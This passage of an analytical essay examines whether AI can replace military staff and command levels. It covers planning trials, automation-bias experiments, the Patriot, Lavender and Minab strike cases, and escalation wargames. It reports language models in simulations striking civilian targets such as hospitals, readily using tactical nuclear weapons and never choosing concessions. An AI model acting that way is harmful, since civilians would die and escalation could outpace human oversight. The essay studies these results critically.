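The agent had an easier job than a real corps staff because it generated much of the world it reported on. If it reported that the division's guns had destroyed a rocket launcher near the crossing site, the students could treat the launcher as destroyed. A real corps staff would have to find out whether the report was true. The organisers also fed the agent's summaries back into it, so its forecasts partly extended a story it had written. The article gives no error count and does not compare the agent with a human headquarters.

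The trial shows that software can help one officer keep a large exercise going, which would let staffs practise more often. Such a system can also add a lot of text. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years but averaged 20 in the trial, and they included an updated commander's intent, which the Army expects a commander to write personally.

### Choosing what to strike

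Few of these trials measured harm to civilians. Drinkall measured it directly in October 2025 and found that models can differ greatly in their strikes on civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 simulated air conflicts. In each run, one model controlled all six countries and chose up to three actions per country on each of 14 turns. The 30 possible actions ranged from diplomacy to bombing a hospital.

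LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. All three attacked dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, roughly 15 to 17 times per run. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate how many civilian casualties to expect from a strike on each kind of target, such as 210 for a hospital. The average estimate for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

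The models played governments rather than staffs, and half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Still, an army could use the test to compare models before buying one. The method would be more useful for a brigade if it gave models and officers the same real planning task, with the hospital on the map and the law of war in the models' instructions.

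### An older game about robots

In a trial at the research organisation RAND, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) automated vehicles but left all the planning to human players. They adapted a commercial board game about companies of US and Russian troops and played it twice, once as a baseline and once with AI-enabled vehicles. Their paper, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, sometimes comes up in discussions of AI and command, but it did not test an automated staff.

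In the game, the remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit, and they compared badly with both crewed and fully autonomous ones. This supports Petraeus and Flanagan's worry about relying on a radio link. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait. The designers' rules determined how well the autonomous vehicles worked, so the game could explore what such machines might be good for but not whether anyone could build them.

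### Which tasks and levels the trials cover

| Staff task | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | Brigade | Fast, with people checking |
| Mission analysis | Brigade, and a staff college scenario | Good text, weak maps, no risk assessments in one trial |
| Drafting courses of action | Battalion, air battle crews, theatre army | From 97 percent viable to a plan that ignored its resources |
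| Playing plans against the enemy | Staff college scenario | Helpful, with people in charge |
| Choosing a plan | None | Untested |
| Writing the order | Brigade | Full draft in half an hour, with errors |
| Updating the picture during a fight | Corps, in a classroom | Good exercise material, accuracy unknown |

The evidence is strongest for tasks that turn one text into another, and the best field example comes from a brigade. The evidence is weak for divisions and real corps, where Barry and Wilcox see the greatest danger. Scale AI advertises a time saving for theatre commands but does not explain how it measured the saving.

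None of these trials removed most of a working staff and then made the commander fight using the resulting plan. The two staff college trials came closest, but they stopped after the second of seven steps. The trials therefore give Jensen and Strohmeyer good reason to automate first drafts, but little reason yet to cut the staff who check them. Most of the trials were also small, took place in schools or laboratories, and relied on their organisers or participants to judge success.

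Some of these results also come from old models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and models of late 2026 are far more capable. They would probably make fewer mistakes with travel times and draw much better maps. The 2026 trials may have used newer models, but the accounts of those trials do not name the models used. The older models' calculation errors should therefore count for little against automated staffs today, and their successes do not show how newer models would handle a whole plan.

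Some of the failures had less to do with the model. An agent may omit risk assessments because nobody asked for them, a team may defend a plan because software wrote it, and jamming may leave a headquarters without its tools. A better model could even make people defer to it more, since they check less carefully when the answers are nearly always right.

### A trial that could settle the question

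Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to choose one headquarters as a testbed for new staff designs. They would use AI to shrink the sections that produce information, and largely keep the people who coordinate it and answer for it. They also warn that a small staff may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief in a crisis. A testbed would reveal such practical problems, but it would not show whether the smaller staff plans better than a full one, because an unusually good commander or an easy exercise could explain the result.

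To test automated staffs at each command level, an outside body would have to give the same problems to four kinds of team at battalion, brigade and division: a full staff without AI, a full staff with AI, a small staff with AI, and a commander with only software. Including a full staff with AI would separate the benefit of the software from the effect of removing people. The outside body would assign officers to teams at random and give every team the same untidy reports. Experienced judges would score the plans without knowing who had written them, and each team would then fight its plan against a human opponent.

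The organisers would also plant problems, such as a map that shows the hospital's old building, a report that places the enemy's guns in the wrong valley, and a network failure ten hours into planning. They could count the errors that reached the final order, including those the staff never noticed. During the fight they would measure losses, harm to civilians and how long each team took to recover when its first landing failed. Afterwards the commander would have to explain the plan without notes.

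Such a trial would need many runs. If one kind of team produced plans that succeeded half the time and another produced plans that succeeded 70 percent of the time, the organisers would need about 93 plans from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Full brigade exercises are far too rare for that, so most runs would have to be simulated, with a few field exercises to check that the simulation was realistic.

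If small teams matched full staffs on the planted problems as well as the routine ones, Jensen and Strohmeyer would have a strong case at that level. If the small teams kept up on routine work but missed the hospital and the false report, Barry and Wilcox would have the stronger case. Either result could soon be out of date, because armies would have replaced the software by the end of a year-long trial. The organisers would therefore need to keep the problems secret and run the software teams again with each new model.

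## Whether a more senior commander can still exercise judgment

In those trials, junior and mid-ranking officers often caught the software's mistakes. If an army replaces those officers, someone more senior has to catch the mistakes, which at the river would be the colonel. Moving the decision up a level helps only if the person there has time to examine a proposal, information beyond what the software supplies, and enough independence to refuse. A colonel has more authority than a captain but may have less time and know less about the street in question.

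### Sixty proposals an hour

Suppose that software runs four battalions under the colonel, that each battalion sends up 15 strike proposals an hour, and that a proper check takes five minutes. For each proposal, the colonel has to look at a recent picture of the target, see what is next to it, find out why the software classified it as military and weigh the likely harm. A colonel who did nothing else could check 12 of the 60 proposals each hour, and the other 48 would wait or be approved after only a glance.

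If three of the 60 proposals are flawed and the colonel picks 12 at random to check, the chance of checking all three is under 1 percent. The colonel could instead give every proposal one minute, but that may not be enough time to find a flaw.

The brigade could add people. Sixty checks take five hours of work, so five officers could just manage them if they never paused. This suits campaigners for meaningful human control, because a person would decide on each attack. It also loses much of the labour saved by automation, since those officers would be doing, from further away, work that the battalions' captains and majors used to do.

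It could also cut the number of proposals to 12. If it did so by attacking less, campaigners would again be satisfied. If software discarded the other 48, the arrangement would resemble Jensen and Strohmeyer's staff, where agents sift the proposals and a commander chooses from what is left. Barry and Wilcox might accept a version in which the colonel saw the 12 strikes most likely to widen the war and had deliberately authorised software to handle the rest. In both software arrangements, the colonel depends on the software to recognise which proposals matter.

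Petraeus and Flanagan would have the colonel set rules in advance. If limits on area, time and target type settled 50 of the 60 proposals, the colonel could review the other ten within the hour, with ten minutes left. But the colonel would have judged those 50 only as a class, and one outdated map could make the rules wrong for many of them.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Even an officer with five minutes may simply agree with the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random,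 and they could change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of those rounds. When an algorithm advised them, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. People changed their answers more often when the task was harder.

Changing an answer could be reasonable, because the advice could be right. In the practice rounds, participants identified barely more than half of the aircraft correctly, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment was a better measure of how much people relied on a recommendation than of whether they relied on it too much.

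A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguished good advice from bad. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

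Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of trials with wrong advice, cadets accepted an estimated 8.3 percent of the recommendations, or about one in twelve, and the public accepted an estimated 18.2 percent. The cadets made these errors on a task they could check for themselves. If the cadets' rate held at the river, a colonel who received three flawed proposals an hour and checked them all would still approve about one every four hours.

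The comparison suggests that training may help, but it cannot prove it, because the cadets started out better at the task and took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets did respond sensibly to how much their adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way. But they were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 45 percent of trials, perhaps because they distrusted it or were sure of their first answer.

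Overriding the software can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Unlike the colonel, the cadets committed to their own answers before they saw the software's. The colonel sees the proposal first and may anchor on it, as the War College team did with Donovan's plan. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore produce fewer flawed proposals but leave the colonel less likely to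 catch each one.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking, its system for telling friend from foe, and the units' practice of defaulting to the automated settings all contributed.

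In the Tornado's case, approval was up to the crew of one battery, the air-defence equivalent of a company. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. From their screens alone, they had little chance of catching the error. The battalion headquarters above them might have caught it, which makes this a fairly good case for a more senior check. But the battalion would have needed a working link to the battery and would have had to answer within the minute.

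The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board called for giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. These changes would strengthen the people already making the decision rather than move approval to a higher headquarters.

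### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. According to the magazine, the main check was whether the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

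Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept.

The two accounts differ on which level made the important decision. In the magazine's version, intelligence officers had to approve the names and could not have caught a wrong one in 20 seconds. Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks, since dozens of them take well under an hour. The officers may have stopped believing that their checks were useful. In the other account, commanders made the decisive judgment earlier, when they set how certain an identification had to be. An officer reviewing a single name could not correct a threshold that was too low for all of them.

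A senior commander is well placed to check a threshold because somebody can sample the names and count the errors. According to +972, the army did this, found that about one name in ten was wrong, and went ahead. If so, the senior level knew the error rate and accepted it.

### Maven and the Minab school

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

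The first day's rate was about 42 targets an hour, not far below the colonel's 60. Checking 1,000 targets for five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, which four officers on duty around the clock could have done in a day. A thorough check of a doubtful site takes much longer, and automation tends to remove the people who would do it. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people using Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that cuts its staff that far has few people left to spend a day checking one compound.

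On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, puts the toll at 157 or more, most of them children. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an initial US investigation indicated the American military had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

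The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, summarised by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article whose headline goes further than its contents. Officials involved in the unpublished review described several failures together:

- US databases listed the compound as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main database.
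- The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
- Staff had minutes for work that used to take hours. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag this.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed.

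How much AI contributed is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The former officials quoted in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) hold people responsible. Nothing published so far establishes that software mistook a school for a military building. There is much stronger evidence that old data stayed on the list and that nobody with the power to remove the target rechecked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that AI can amplify such a failure without having created the bad intelligence. If staff did rely on Maven to warn them, they made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

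Central Command, the four-star headquarters for the region, ran the campaign, but the Pentagon has not disclosed who approved this strike. Someone at that level could have caught the error, because the school was a fixed site, the analyst's note was seven years old, and by 2018 satellite images showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

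The Minab strike is also hard to reconcile with the view that the person nearest the target judges best. It used long-range Tomahawk missiles, and no American lieutenant was watching the street. The people who could have protected the school worked in headquarters, where they had access to imagery and old files.

Speed made their work harder. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a September 16 hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. Commanders may have good reasons to hit many targets on the first night, before the enemy can disperse. But a school and a naval base do not move, so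 staff could have checked them before the war. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, which suggests that some of the strikes could have waited.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He is less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat that mistake faster.

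### Which AI officers trust

A commander who distrusts the software should be more willing to refuse it. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the US draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's accuracy and purpose, how many civilians died, and who regulated it.

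*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports that officers' average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when a person kept some control. International regulation also raised their trust. It makes sense to trust accurate software more, but that trust makes its rare errors harder to catch. Regulation could also make errors harder to catch if officers assume someone else has already done the checking, as some staff apparently assumed of Maven.

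The sample was small, with usable answers from nearly 100 officers, and Lushenko cautioned in an article for the Modern War Institute that it does not represent the US military.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the survey described technology on ground, air and space platforms and did not vary the level of command. He notes that earlier research, including his own with Robert Sparrow on cadets, found that servicemembers distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, but he expects the attitudes in this survey to hold from tactics to strategy. Both could be true if officers use the same criteria at every level and apply them more strictly to strategy, but these data cannot show whether they do.

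Another of Lushenko's experiments did address the level of command, dividing AI-enabled warfare into four types according to whether decisions were tactical or strategic and whether a human or a machine had oversight. Officers sometimes supported adopting technology they did not trust. A colonel in that position might check each of the system's proposals carefully, or might approve them all because the army has told everyone to use it.

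### Measuring whether approval is real

Planted errors would help to compare staffs, and they can also show what an approver does. The organisers of an exercise might hide six bad proposals among the colonel's 60, such as one that labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. The results for three imaginary colonels show why a refusal rate means little by itself.

| | Planted errors refused (of 6) | Sound proposals refused (of 54) | Refusal rate |
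|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel A | 5 | 1 | 10% |
| Colonel B | 1 | 5 | 10% |
| Colonel C | 6 | 30 | 60% |

Colonels A and B refuse equally often, but only A finds the errors. Colonel C finds them all but also blocks more than half of the good proposals, which in a real crossing could leave the boats exposed to enemy armour. A refusal rate close to zero would still be a warning sign in any headquarters whose software is known to make mistakes.

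The organisers would need many planted errors, because an officer who caught 30 out of 30 might still miss nearly one in ten over the long run, by the usual 95 percent standard. The software should warn of some errors but not others, to test for errors of omission. For a random share of proposals, the officer could also judge the target before seeing the recommendation. If the officer approved far more flawed targets after seeing it, the recommendation would be strongly influencing the decisions.

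Independence is harder to test in an exercise, where refusing has no consequences for the officer. In real operations, armies could record how often a superior overruled a refusal, how often the software proposed a refused target again, and whether officers who often refused received worse evaluations. They could also follow Lewis's advice and investigate a sample of approved strikes afterwards, including some that nobody had complained about. That would show which errors the approver missed, and whether the information needed to catch them was available at that level or only at another.

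To compare levels of command, the organisers could give the same planted errors to captains, colonels and generals, each with the workload and information they would have in war. They could then raise the number of proposals per hour until the officers caught fewer of the errors. If colonels began to miss errors at 20 proposals an hour, the brigade would have to limit its software to fewer than 20 or assign more people to review them.

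## Whether automating several command levels speeds up escalation

Fighting continues while a commander checks what the software proposes. If software also runs the units below, the fighting may speed up, and a small clash could become a much larger one before anyone senior understands how it began. Petraeus and Flanagan, who want autonomous formations, acknowledge that this could happen.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, such as a drone straying and hitting the wrong country. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that provokes the opponent more than expected, such as a corps destroying a radar without realising what else the enemy uses it for. Automating several command levels could make both more likely.

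### Four reviews of one incident

Suppose the enemy's national border lies ten kilometres beyond the far bank, and both sides have so far kept the fighting west of it. One of the brigade's drones chases a vehicle over the border and destroys it there. The enemy responds by shelling a supply depot it had left alone. Someone has to work out what happened and decide whether to stop, explain or hit back harder.

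Suppose that with people at every level, the battalion, brigade, division and corps each take ten minutes to review an incident, and the two sides trade fire every ten minutes. If software takes over the lower three levels, each of their reviews takes ten seconds, but machines on both sides may then trade fire every 30 seconds.

| Arrangement | Time for all four reviews | Time between exchanges | Exchanges before the corps commander finishes |
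|---|---|---|---|
| People at every level | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| Software at the lower three levels, fire at the old pace | 10.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Software at the lower three levels, machines trading fire | 10.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 |

When machines trade fire, the corps commander finishes nearly four times sooner but must deal with the results of five times as many exchanges, so the faster reporting does not make up for the faster fighting. If the army had automated its reports and left the pace of fire alone, the commander would have been better off than before. With these review times, automation helps as long as exchanges are more than about two minutes and 40 seconds apart. An army can therefore set the speed of its reports separately from its own pace of fire, although it cannot choose the enemy's pace.

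Each level with a human commander is also a chance to stop the exchange. Suppose every commander has a 30 percent chance of noticing that the drone crossed the border by mistake and halting the exchange. If four commanders judge independently, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will halt it. If programs that never halt the exchange replace the lower three commanders, the chance falls to the corps commander's 30 percent.

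If each of the three programs were as likely as a human commander to order a halt, the overall chance of a halt would return to 76 percent, provided the programs made different mistakes. Three copies of one model using the same map, with the border in the wrong place, would count as only one check, and the overall chance would be about 51 percent.

People can also escalate a conflict. A captain who has just lost friends may shell a village, and the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their ship's system had correctly identified. Automating a command level also removes these human risks. The argument that automation speeds up escalation assumes that commanders calm more incidents than they escalate. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured it for each level.

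The reports also change on their way up. The battalion's software might record that a drone destroyed a vehicle and that enemy artillery then fired. The brigade's software, with the border in the wrong place, might label this an unprovoked attack on the depot. The division's software might then summarise it as the enemy "widening the war", which is what the corps commander reads. Human staffs also distort reports, but a general can telephone a captain and ask what he saw. Software could at least attach the drone's video to every summary, but that would help only if someone at corps had time to watch it.

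### The radars behind the river

The enemy's machines may react in kind. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, gives four reasons to worry about this in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). One is that a country facing weapons that decide at machine speed may fear a sudden, crippling attack and strike first. Another is that fighting, once begun, may move too fast for political leaders to exchange messages or consider a way out.

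Laird's third reason concerns the air-defence radars that the corps may want to destroy. He imagines a Russian invasion of the Baltic states around 2030. NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to help push the invaders out. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow may mistake these conventional strikes for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use them while it still can.

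At the river, the corps commander might know which radars also warn of nuclear attack. The division's planning software might have data showing only that destroying one of those radars would make the sky safer for drones. If the software listed that radar among 80 targets, a tired general could approve a strike with nuclear significance without noticing it.

Laird also expects machines to misread restraint. If the corps orders its artillery to hold fire for an hour so that diplomats can talk, enemy software programmed to exploit every opportunity might detect the weaker fire and attack. An enemy captain could make the same mistake, but a superior could tell him about the talks. Software would need a way to receive that information and a rule for using it.

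### RAND's game

Laird contributed to the best-known wargame on this question, which RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

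Automating several command levels did speed up escalation in the game. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Wong recalls that it was "a different game" after the fighting went on to kill people. The researchers had speculated that robots might only destroy one another and that nobody would care much.

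The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. A general who hands a formation over to software shows the enemy that nobody will lose their nerve at the last moment, which might make the enemy back off. If the enemy doesn't, the general has removed the people who could have stopped the exchange. The enemy also has to understand the signal, and RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

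This was a single exploratory game, and RAND called for more. In any game about future weapons, someone has to decide how the imagined machines behave, and a different choice could lead to less escalation. Everyone in the scenario also had autonomous systems, so the game offered no comparison with the same crisis fought by people. It shows one way machine speed could widen a war, but not how likely that is.

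### Language models in charge of states

Researchers have since put language models in command during simulated crises. Kenneth Payne of King's College London summarises two studies from 2024 before presenting his own. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

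In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of moves.

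Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only the side responsible. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. The drone that strays over the border creates the same problem, because only the side that sent it knows the strike was a mistake.

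Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Each scenario either had a deadline or did not, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Even so, the difference is large enough to give an army reason to be cautious about assigning planning software a mission with a fixed end time, which most military orders have.

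Researchers disagree about why language models are aggressive in war games. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who criticise such games in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), suspect the training data, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect the games. Their *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, played by language models. The models avoided war, even when Red received extra nuclear weapons, but used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

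League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. But if explicit goals do cause the aggression, that would be a problem for automated staffs, because a brigade always receives a mission, such as seizing a crossing site by first light, while a head of state can choose what to aim for. The brigade's planning software would nearly always be working under the condition in which League and Dawson's models became violent. It might help if commanders stated in their intent what the brigade must not risk as well as what it must achieve.

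Other simulations have produced less alarming results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that escalation often stayed limited. The models usually used nuclear strikes only for military purposes, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. These results are still grim, but they do not suggest that a model in charge will inevitably escalate to the highest level.

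Nearly all of this research puts the language model in charge of a state, as Drinkall's air-war simulations did. Planning software in a brigade can choose which road to shell and how soon to shell it again, but it cannot surrender territory or threaten a capital with missiles. The crisis simulations therefore give some reason to keep language models away from decisions about war and peace, but they are poor evidence about software that fills the middle levels of command under a human general.

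### Why better information might calm a crisis

Benjamin Jensen, who wants to replace much of the Napoleonic staff with AI agents, also led one of the few experiments on whether AI makes crises more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government.

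The organisers had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis always got worse. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomatic, informational, military and economic actions. Purple then launched a limited missile attack on Orange and finally struck bases, satellites and early-warning radars across the region.

The two groups were about equally forceful in the opening round, and they gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout. The researchers conclude that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it had only 29 players, around 15 in each group, and would probably have missed anything but a very large difference. The players also discussed their choices together, so one persuasive person could have influenced a whole group.

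After Purple's large attack, players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes and tried to leave room to de-escalate. Those who did not know hit back harder, though without using nuclear weapons. Some argued that they had to escalate to end the crisis. If this result holds in larger games, not knowing about an opponent's AI may increase the risk of escalation more than the AI itself does.

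The players who knew about Purple's AI also discussed attacking the part of its network that supported decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. CSIS warns that software meant to speed up decisions at several command levels could pull senior leaders into an escalation trap. The experiment did not test this warning, which is close to the worry about the river.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiment on automation bias with Lauren Kahn, gives a different reason for calm. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a country's willingness to connect its nuclear weapons to unreliable software depends largely on how sure it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with submarines that nobody can find has little reason to do so, but one that fears losing its weapons in the first hour may be more tempted.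 Horowitz gives North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples.

He also thinks faster software could give leaders more time to doubt a warning. If a program detects a missile launch two minutes sooner, they have two more minutes to decide whether to believe it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. A faster system might have given him longer to think, but he might have been less willing to disbelieve a system with an excellent record.

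Horowitz expects the danger to change as armed forces learn. Early users tend to trust a new technology too much. After accidents and disappointments they may trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes closer to matching its reliability. This is plausible for equipment that stays the same for years. An army that installs a new model every few months may find that its officers' experience applies to software it no longer uses, and large wars are too rare to provide much experience.

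Horowitz's argument is also mainly about nuclear weapons. Secure submarines may keep a government from automating its missile launches, but they give it no reason to slow a brigade's drones. He recognises that fast conventional fighting could put pressure on nuclear decisions. Leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or let subordinates launch without asking permission.

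The argument that automation can calm a crisis is strongest for automated reporting. In the timing example, clearer and quicker information helped the corps commander until the machines began firing faster. Neither CSIS nor Horowitz shows that commanders would be safer if software at the lower levels also decided when to fire.

### Varying the number of automated levels

None of these studies varied the number of command levels that software ran and compared the results. RAND gave everyone autonomous systems, CSIS varied what players knew about a rival, and the language-model studies automated the head of state. Tarraf and colleagues automated vehicles at a low command level but did not study escalation.

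An experiment could start with the drone that strays over the border. In one version, officers would run the battalion, brigade, division and corps. In others, software would replace the battalion's commander and staff, then the brigade's as well, then the division's. A human would always command the corps. The organisers would vary the pace of fire separately from the number of automated levels, so that they could tell which one caused any change in escalation. They could also compare three copies of one model with three different models.

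They would then count the exchanges before the corps commander's first order, and record whether the fighting spread to new places or targets. They would also ask the commander which side had crossed the border first. A wrong answer would show that the reports had become distorted on the way up, even if the game ended without escalation.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargaming for research on AI and nuclear crises. It describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. One game can evidently change minds, but measuring the effect of automating each level would take many more. If the fighting spread in 20 percent of games with people at every level and 40 percent of games with software at three levels, organisers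 would need about 82 games of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Few armies could spare enough officers for that. Language models could play most of the games, since they can play hundreds in hours, as League and Dawson point out. But a thousand games with one model would only repeat that model's tendencies. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. The organisers would need officers to play some of the games to check whether the models behaved anything like them.

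### Forced pauses

An army can limit its machines before that experiment is done, most simply by pausing them. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to find out why. But nobody can halt two opposing armies at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders.

Suppose the brigade's machines must stop after three exchanges until a person tells them to continue. They would stop after 90 seconds, and the corps commander would finish reviewing the incident nine minutes later. If the enemy's machines kept firing every 30 seconds, the brigade would take 18 unanswered attacks during those nine minutes. Enemy software might also treat the pause as an opening, so Laird's warning about restraint applies here too.

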